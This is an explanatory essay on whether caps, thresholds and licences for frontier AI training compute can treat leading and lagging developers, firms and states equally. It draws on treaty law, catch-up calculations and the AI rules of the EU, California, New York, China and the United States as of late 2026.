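# Can Limits on Frontier AI Training Bind All Developers Equally?

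## What would it mean for a training limit to bind everyone equally?

Limits on AI training forbid the largest computations used to build AI systems, or attach conditions to them. People propose such limits because systems built with more computation have tended to be more capable, and because they doubt that safety work is keeping up. Most of the proposals date from 2023 or later. They range from requiring developers to notify a government before a large project begins to an international ban on projects above a fixed size. Critics often reply that any such limit would favour somebody, usually whoever is ahead when it starts. Whether they are right depends on what equal treatment means and who counts as everyone.

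The question became pressing in autumn 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and in a second part that November. On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for stronger international control of frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China was among the signatories (*Hindustan Times*, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). As of early December, no binding international cap on training exists. The leaders' statement sets no technical thresholds, and the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in late September has no legal force (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, 2026).

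### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. The model produces an output, and a program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this across a huge body of text or other data. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Total FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, which measures how fast a chip or data centre works. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two. The difference matters because a limit on total FLOP restricts which training runs a developer may carry out, while capping FLOP per second restricts the hardware it may own.

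One can count a run from the hardware side:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

The Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sixteen of them running at full speed for a week would perform about 10²² FLOP, though real runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of the peak. Compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. A standard language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

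The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. A run of that size would take about 145,000 H100s 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

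These numbers are less certain than they look. When a developer does not publish the compute used to train a model, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware, the budget or even the model's test scores, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. Researchers also disagree about what to include in the total. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports a dispute over whether to count only pre-training, the long first stage, or also later refinement and the computation the model uses once in service. The choice affects developers differently, because a limit on pre-training alone barely constrains a developer that uses most of its compute afterwards.

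Regulators focus on compute because chips are physical objects that a government can count, tax or withhold, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors have few factories to watch. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. A concealed site just below that size would need about four years to match the Grok 4 run, but only a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

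So visibility is good at the very top but drops quickly below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company but only 15 per cent to a particular building. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions with compute rules and finds that none of them independently checks those reports by technical means. If developers who report honestly carry a burden that dishonest ones escape, identical rules already bind developers unequally.

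### Thresholds, caps and licences

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value. A developer above the threshold may have to file a report or pay for a safety test, but the training run can go ahead. A compute cap is an amount that no run may exceed. A licence is permission that a developer must get from an authority before starting a run.

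Drafters often combine them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an international authority would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, about what sixteen chips can do in a week, and the parties would prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The UN board's brief sketches a licensing system in which developers register and give notice of a large run, and companies that rent out computing power check for that notice before providing the computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a control at an earlier stage, making bulk purchases of the latest chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme.

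Thresholds, caps and licences can each affect developers unequally, but in different ways. A threshold brings paperwork and delay, which a large company can handle more easily than a small one. A cap blocks training runs above a set size, so it first affects whichever developer was about to start one. A licence depends partly on an official's judgement, so two applicants who meet the same written conditions can get different answers.

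None of the three limits capability directly. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving under a cap, even one lower than the compute developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Finke pictures a cap that the parties raise in steps as conditions improve. Other writers expect pressure to lower it, since a 10²⁵ FLOP run that is harmless one year may not be a few years later.

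### Three senses of equality

People who call a training limit fair or unfair can have different kinds of equality in mind. Equality of rule means that the same written obligation applies to everyone. Equality of effect is more demanding, because the obligation must burden everyone about equally and leave no one's relative position worse. Equality of voice means that everyone bound by the rule has the same say in making, changing and enforcing it.

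Suppose a treaty caps every new run at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer A already has a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developer B has never gone above 10²⁵. The text is identical for both, so equality of rule holds. Equality of effect fails, because A can go on selling a model larger than any B may train. A has a grievance too, since it can't do another run that large, while B can still increase its runs tenfold. The drafters could let B make one run at A's size, which would bring the effects closer together, but the rule would no longer be identical for both. If A's home government alone could veto changes to the cap, equality of voice would fail with or without that exception.

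A threshold can be the same for every developer and still burden some more than others. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, raised this kind of objection in late 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said a startup that merely adapts an openly available model of that size would face the full regulatory burden, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026).

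A single document can provide for other kinds of equality without giving every party an equal voice in every decision. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. But Article 23 names five permanent members of the Security Council, and Article 27 gives each of them a veto over the Council's substantive decisions.

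### Four ways to single someone out

Drafters who want to treat one actor differently can name it, as the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. Naming makes the unequal treatment explicit but also rigid, because the list stays the same as states gain or lose power unless the parties amend the text.

They can also use a cut-off date. A treaty might ban new models above a certain size but exempt every model that exists on the day it takes effect, which lawyers call grandfathering. Such a clause contains no names, but everyone negotiating it knows who has the models. A developer that has no such model by that date cannot qualify for the exemption later, whatever it does.

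A third method is a criterion that only one actor meets. A special duty for "any site with the power of 1.5 million H100s or more" sounds general, but on Epoch AI's November 2026 figures it would apply to only one known data centre. Unlike a date, a criterion can come to cover more actors over time. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and the duty would then apply to Meta too. This makes criteria the hardest kind of clause to judge, because the same words can single out one developer without naming it in one year and be a fair general rule two years later. A critic has to ask whether the drafters chose the number for a reason connected with risk.

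Finally, drafters can write a rule for everyone and then add an exemption. Some exemptions help weaker developers; the California report notes that thresholds often exempt certain entities to encourage innovation. Others create a monopoly, as in a proposal by the researcher Tolga Bilge, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP. Every company and country would face the same prohibition, so whether the rule treated them equally would depend on who controlled the laboratory.

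### States, firms and consent

So far "everyone" has covered both companies and countries, but the law treats them differently. A frontier developer, meaning a company or state body that trains models at or near the largest current scale, is usually a private firm. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as an agreement between states. A treaty that caps training would therefore oblige the United States or China to stop runs above the cap, but it would not bind Anthropic or Alibaba until national law imposed that duty on them. In some countries, courts can apply certain treaties without a further statute, but only because the national constitution gives those treaties that force.

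Under Article 27 of the Convention, a state cannot justify breaching a treaty by pointing to its own domestic law, so a government whose legislature blocks the law would still be in violation. Article 29 makes a treaty binding across a party's entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise, so the cap would cover a foreign company's data centre on that territory. It might not cover the same company's data centre in a country outside the treaty, and the UN board's brief lists renting capacity in another jurisdiction among the known ways around hardware controls.

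A limit that treats states equally can also treat firms unequally. If a treaty allowed each state one training run a year above some threshold, a country's only frontier developer would be sure of getting that run, while five developers in another country would have to compete for theirs. Giving each firm the same allowance could instead treat states unequally, because a government could increase its country's total by splitting a company in two.

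The sovereign equality in the Charter is equality of legal standing. States may still differ in power and obligations and may accept unequal bargains, but no group of states may legislate for the rest. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article in a sister convention, calls this a fundamental principle of international law and finds that the drafters argued about its consequences and exceptions but hardly debated the principle itself. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter, but the article does not mention trade pressure.

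The one recognised exception is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes custom, meaning a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law (Article 38). For example, the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. But custom usually takes years of consistent practice to form, and training compute grows fivefold each year. In practice, a cap that binds "everyone" would bind only the states that joined it.

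Even the parties to a treaty may not stay bound by the same rule. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Most treaties can work under that default, but a compute cap would need frequent revision. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, one would have the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the cap, and two other researchers recommend changing it as often as every couple of months. Under the default rule, each state that refused an amendment would keep an older and looser cap than the states that accepted it.

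## Can one compute cap treat leaders and followers alike?

States that agree to limit training runs must still choose what form the limit takes. They could set a common ceiling for all runs, allow every developer's largest run to grow by up to the same factor each year, or order every developer to cut its largest run by the same percentage. Or they could fix a ratio between developers, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships. The first three satisfy equality of rule, but they have very different effects on who is ahead.

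### Four limits and three developers

The following example is illustrative. Developer A's largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B's used 1 × 10²⁶ and C's used 1 × 10²⁵, so A is five times ahead of B and fifty times ahead of C. Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling at A's current size, while B and C go on increasing their runs fourfold a year. The time a follower needs to catch up is:

years to draw level = ln(ceiling ÷ follower's largest run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

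For B that is ln 5 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.2 years. For C it is ln 50 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.8 years. After that, A's runs are no larger than B's or C's.

If every developer may instead double its largest run each year, A's largest run stays five times the size of B's however long the treaty lasts, because both grow by the same factor. An equal percentage cut preserves the lead for the same reason. The table shows the position after three years. The 80 per cent cut and the 5:3:1 ratio are arbitrary choices.

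| Form of limit | A (FLOP) | B (FLOP) | C (FLOP) | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶, followers growing fourfold a year | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | none | none |
| Every run may double each year | 4 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 times | 50 times |
| One cut of 80 per cent | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 times | 50 times |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3:1, A held at its current size | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 times | 5 times |

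So a ceiling favours followers, while a common growth rate or an equal cut favours the leader. A fixed ratio favours whoever bargained best. A 5:3:1 ratio lets B and C gain ground but never catch up, and it leaves no share for a developer that starts later.

Capability seems to follow ratios of training compute more than differences, which weakens an objection A could make, that an 80 per cent cut takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP from it and only 8 × 10²⁴ from C. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale and found that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute. On their average estimate, a fivefold lead in compute corresponds to about 0.27 units. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so A's lead over B amounts to roughly six months, and a limit that preserves the ratio between them would leave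 that lead unchanged.

A common growth rate favours A if B would have been catching up without a treaty, but it protects B if A would have been pulling away. Chip ownership has been getting more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five large American technology companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies also rent capacity to others, so their share is only a rough guide to who can train large models, but the trend suggests that some followers might do better under a growth limit than under no limit.

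The negotiators may not know how much compute the leader uses, either. A's figure matches the estimate for Grok 4, but newer runs may be larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train its Claude Mythos model. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Both are guesses, but if they are close, a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ that was meant to freeze the leader would instead stop Anthropic from repeating a run it has already done.

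### Better methods under a fixed cap

The table counts only operations, but better methods get more out of each one, as Finke noted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years into a treaty would reach the same capability as a run 27 times as large at the treaty's start.

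Newer estimates differ widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four of them into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. They don't all measure quite the same thing, since Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model and the other two look at training. The data are also poor, partly because most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years.

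Even the middle of this range matters for a treaty. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the current pace. That estimate could be too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and found that the most important improvements save more compute in larger runs. Two such improvements account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated from very small models, but if the pattern holds at the frontier, a cap would also slow progress in methods. A common growth rate would then be harsher on C, because C would gain less than A from each discovery while its runs stayed fifty times smaller.

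Methods that everyone knows help every developer that trains a new model, but private methods help only the developers that have them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. Below the frontier, developers differ much more in what they get from the same compute. DeepSeek is about 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient. A cap would even out compute, the main source of difference at the frontier, so private methods would account for more of the remaining differences.

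Suppose A's private methods get twice as much from each operation as B's. When both reach the ceiling, A still has the equivalent of twice B's compute. Without a treaty, B could make up for its weaker methods by using more chips, but the ceiling would prevent that. But the developer with the largest runs may not have the best methods. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, despite having more pre-training data than any other model, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked its competitors' improvements. A ceiling would hurt a developer in that position more than one that had learned to do more with less compute.

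Followers do pick up methods over time, but researchers disagree about how fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work. A commenter objected that a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because almost any later model looks efficient beside them. If C's training runs grow fourfold a year, it matches A's present model in about 1.6 years with threefold annual improvement in its methods, and in less than one year with sixteenfold improvement.

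### Models trained before the cap

A cap on new training runs usually leaves existing models in service. Scher and colleagues, who propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, count between 50 and 100 models that were already above it in mid-2025. They exempt these models partly because nobody can recall the openly released ones. Followers can use the open models as freely as anyone, but if A has kept its best model private, exempting it helps only A and its customers.

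How long that advantage lasts depends on how high the ceiling is. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B can match A's old model within about 1.2 years through larger runs alone, or in about eight months if methods also improve threefold a year. At 10²⁴ FLOP, every new run would be at least 500 times smaller than A's old one. Methods improving threefold a year would take more than five years to make up the difference, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to prevent such improvement. A's old model could then remain the best in the world for as long as the treaty lasted.

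The parties might also lower the ceiling each year to cancel out better methods. If methods improved threefold a year, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to a third every year to hold capability steady. B could then match A's old model but never surpass it.

A grandfathered model can also help its owner train new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. If the treaty counts only the new run, A can benefit from the compute it used to train the teacher without counting it toward the cap. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the total, but inspectors would then have to trace where the training data came from.

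### Compute that a pre-training cap does not count

According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training (later refinement) of a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gain of about a year of progress at the frontier. A cap on pre-training alone would have allowed this gain. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by counting every computation that changes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

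Inference, the computation a model uses when it runs, changes no parameters, so even that broader count excludes it. A developer with more chips can let its model reason for longer or run more copies at once. Falling inference prices help followers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold of that.

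The leader may get more out of inference if it uses its models to do AI research. Tadepalli simulates a developer with a fixed number of researchers and chips whose AI systems improve their own successors. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability. The simulations ignore any need for larger training runs, so they can't show what would happen under a cap. But they do suggest why a leader with a strong grandfathered model and plenty of chips might accept a ceiling on training more readily than the table suggests.

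### Relative gains

A limit could leave both A's and B's governments better off and still fail, because each also cares about how much the other gets. Kenneth Waltz made this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). With no authority above them to provide protection, insecure states ask "Who will gain more?", since a rival may later turn its larger gain into power over them. Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

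U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies. Suppose a ceiling is worth 3 to A's government, because it reduces the risk of an accident, and 5 to B's, because B also catches up with A. If k is 2, A's government values the deal at 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1. It therefore refuses the deal, even though the ceiling would make it safer.

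The leader fears losing its place, while the follower fears that a growth limit or a ratio will make its position permanent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib expect China to refuse a permanent second place. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses a related worry that cautious countries will not stop if less careful ones outside the agreement can then overtake them.

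The usual reply is that if unrestrained development could kill everyone, both governments gain enormously from avoiding it. Adding 10 to each side's gain in the example makes the ceiling worth 13 − 2 × (15 − 13) = 9 to A's government, so it accepts. The gap between the two gains is still 2, but that is now small compared with what both would lose without a deal.

Duncan Snidal narrowed the theory in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), arguing that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states and fades quickly as more take part. A training limit would depend mainly on the United States and China, so his argument gives little reason to expect the concern to fade here. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), held that relative gains obstruct cooperation when a state could use its advantage to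 attack with acceptable losses. On that view, the concern should be acute for AI if governments expect a lead of a few months to bring a military advantage, and mild otherwise.

The reply also works only for governments that believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Even two governments that both prefer any cap to none can disagree about its form. A's government may press for a common growth rate and B's for a ceiling, and each may hold out in the hope that the other is more afraid of failing to agree.

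## Which developers do today's thresholds and licences cover?

None of the main AI laws enacted so far imposes any of these forms of limit. The European Union, California, New York and China instead require some developers to document, test, report or register their models. Each uses its own criteria for who must comply, and these cover quite different groups of developers. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

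| Law | What brings a developer in | Who escapes some or all duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | Selling or releasing in the EU a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Purely military systems; models made only for research | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with lower revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
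| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests | Developers with lower revenue; universities doing research | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Developers with no public service | In force since August 2023 |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, at two levels. European Commission guidelines set the lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that carry "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce dangers such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents.

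Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this higher class. The provider can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. An annex lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission could use this power to designate a distilled model that matches its much larger teacher but that the FLOP test alone would miss. A developer below the threshold therefore can't be certain that its model will stay out of the higher class.

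The July 2026 text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the duties to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whether it is based in the EU or in a third country. An American or Chinese company therefore faces the same written rule as France's Mistral, and can avoid it only by keeping its models off the EU market.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, because the member states never gave the Union power over their national security. A model sold to both armies and businesses is still covered. The Act also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, according to a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024). Most research and testing before a product reaches the market is excluded too. A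 company that trains a very large model and uses it only for its own research therefore falls largely outside the Act.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation, because outsiders can examine the model themselves. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, and it loses the exemption if the model carries systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts another developer's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Europe, that threshold largely answers David Sacks's objection about start-ups that adapt a large open model.

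The Act also has a temporary grandfathering clause. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, while newer models must comply from the start. This mostly helps established companies, but the advantage is small because it expires and the older models are ageing.

The Commission's AI Office can now enforce the AI Act by requesting documents, evaluating models, demanding corrections and imposing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. More than 30 companies that had not published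 training summaries received one, so the lower level of the law covers many more developers than the few best-known ones.

Companies can choose how to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice. Meta did not sign, and Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter. Under the consolidated text in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider of a systemic-risk model must satisfy the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate if it follows neither an approved code nor a European standard. Such a provider has the same duties as a signatory but depends more on the Commission's judgement.

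### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes fine-tuning and other later changes as well as the original training run. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

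The revenue test spares younger companies much of the expense, and counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the test by moving its training into a subsidiary that sells nothing. SB 53 makes no exception for open models. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for military work. Because the law applies once training begins, it covers models that a company never sells. The EU Act mostly does not cover such models.

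New York's legislature first wrote the RAISE Act to cover developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act uses California's tests of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The change from spending to revenue helps companies that have raised and spent a lot of money but have little revenue so far.

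Congress could still override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### China

China's rules have no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for generative AI services apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that some security assessments and filings come before launch, and that regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

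A company that trains a model only for its own use, or for research, has no obligations under these measures, even if the training run is the largest in the country. Zhao also notes that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as offering a service, which leaves a gap in coverage of the open models that Chinese companies often release. This gap makes sense if the main aim is to control what the public reads and sees. China's newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators and recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding.

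A rule that covers every public service can still shut out a whole group of foreign developers in practice. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Beijing has approved no American model for use in China.

### How many models and firms pass each threshold?

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. These 90 per cent intervals are wide because little is known about future investment or how developers will divide their compute among models.

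There are far fewer firms than models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as other frontier developers. Each of the American companies has well over $500 million in annual revenue. It is harder to establish which of them have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because several no longer publish their training compute.

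The cost of a training run limits who can reach these thresholds. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that run costs about $140 million, and one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. A university or small company might reach the EU threshold with a grant or a modest investment. A "small" developer that reaches California's threshold has low sales but rich backers.

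### What changes when a developer needs permission

Under the EU and American state laws, officials intervene after a model's release if something is wrong. A licensing system requires official approval before release, so the model stays unreleased if officials don't act.

China shows how a duty to register can turn into a licensing requirement. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says China's algorithm registry and safety reviews were a light duty at first, but regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's safety and political content satisfied them. Officials could have gained this veto without any change to the written duty to register. The institute opposes AI licensing in general, but its account fits Zhao's description of assessments before launch.

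Delay costs a small firm more than a large one. A start-up that rents 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays $480,000 a day, so a 30-day wait costs it $14.4 million if it has no other work for the chips. Google could keep earning money from its older products during such a wait. Large companies also have lawyers, security staff and regular contact with the officials who decide.

A licence fee would add little to the cost of a frontier training run. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application in fiscal year 2025. A similar fee would add about 3 per cent to the $140 million cost of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP. But at 10²² FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, the chips cost about $14,000 and the fee would be some 300 times as much. Few small developers could pay that. The FDA waives its fee for a small business's first application,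 and an AI regulator could do the same.

The larger worry is what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. If AI developers needed a licence, officials would depend on the established ones for standards because they know most about the technology, and those developers could propose tests that their own models already pass.

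### Does the United States already license model releases?

Several writers say that the US government created such a licence in 2026 without passing a law. MacCarthy calls the use of export controls a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the same case at length. Official documents support part of this claim.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the director of the National Security Agency to use a classified benchmark to decide when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.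 This limits only what officials can do under the order, not any powers they have under other laws.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used such a power when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license will no longer be required" to release Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The list included more than 100 American institutions. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic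 AI Models* reports that the company also promised the government access to models before release.

For those 18 days Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement, so "de facto" is, if anything, too weak a term. OpenAI said it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a wide launch on 8 July. No published order compelled OpenAI to wait, though it had just seen Anthropic placed under a licence requirement.

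Commerce's authority to issue the directive is doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

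The department has not turned the letter into a general rule either. In November it issued a rule with new controls on chips and on remote access to computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that rule also formally removed an older control on the parameters of the most advanced models, which the administration had already declined to enforce. So no published regulation requires every American developer to get a licence before releasing a model. These documents do not limit training either, and Anthropic could have trained a larger model while Mythos was switched off.

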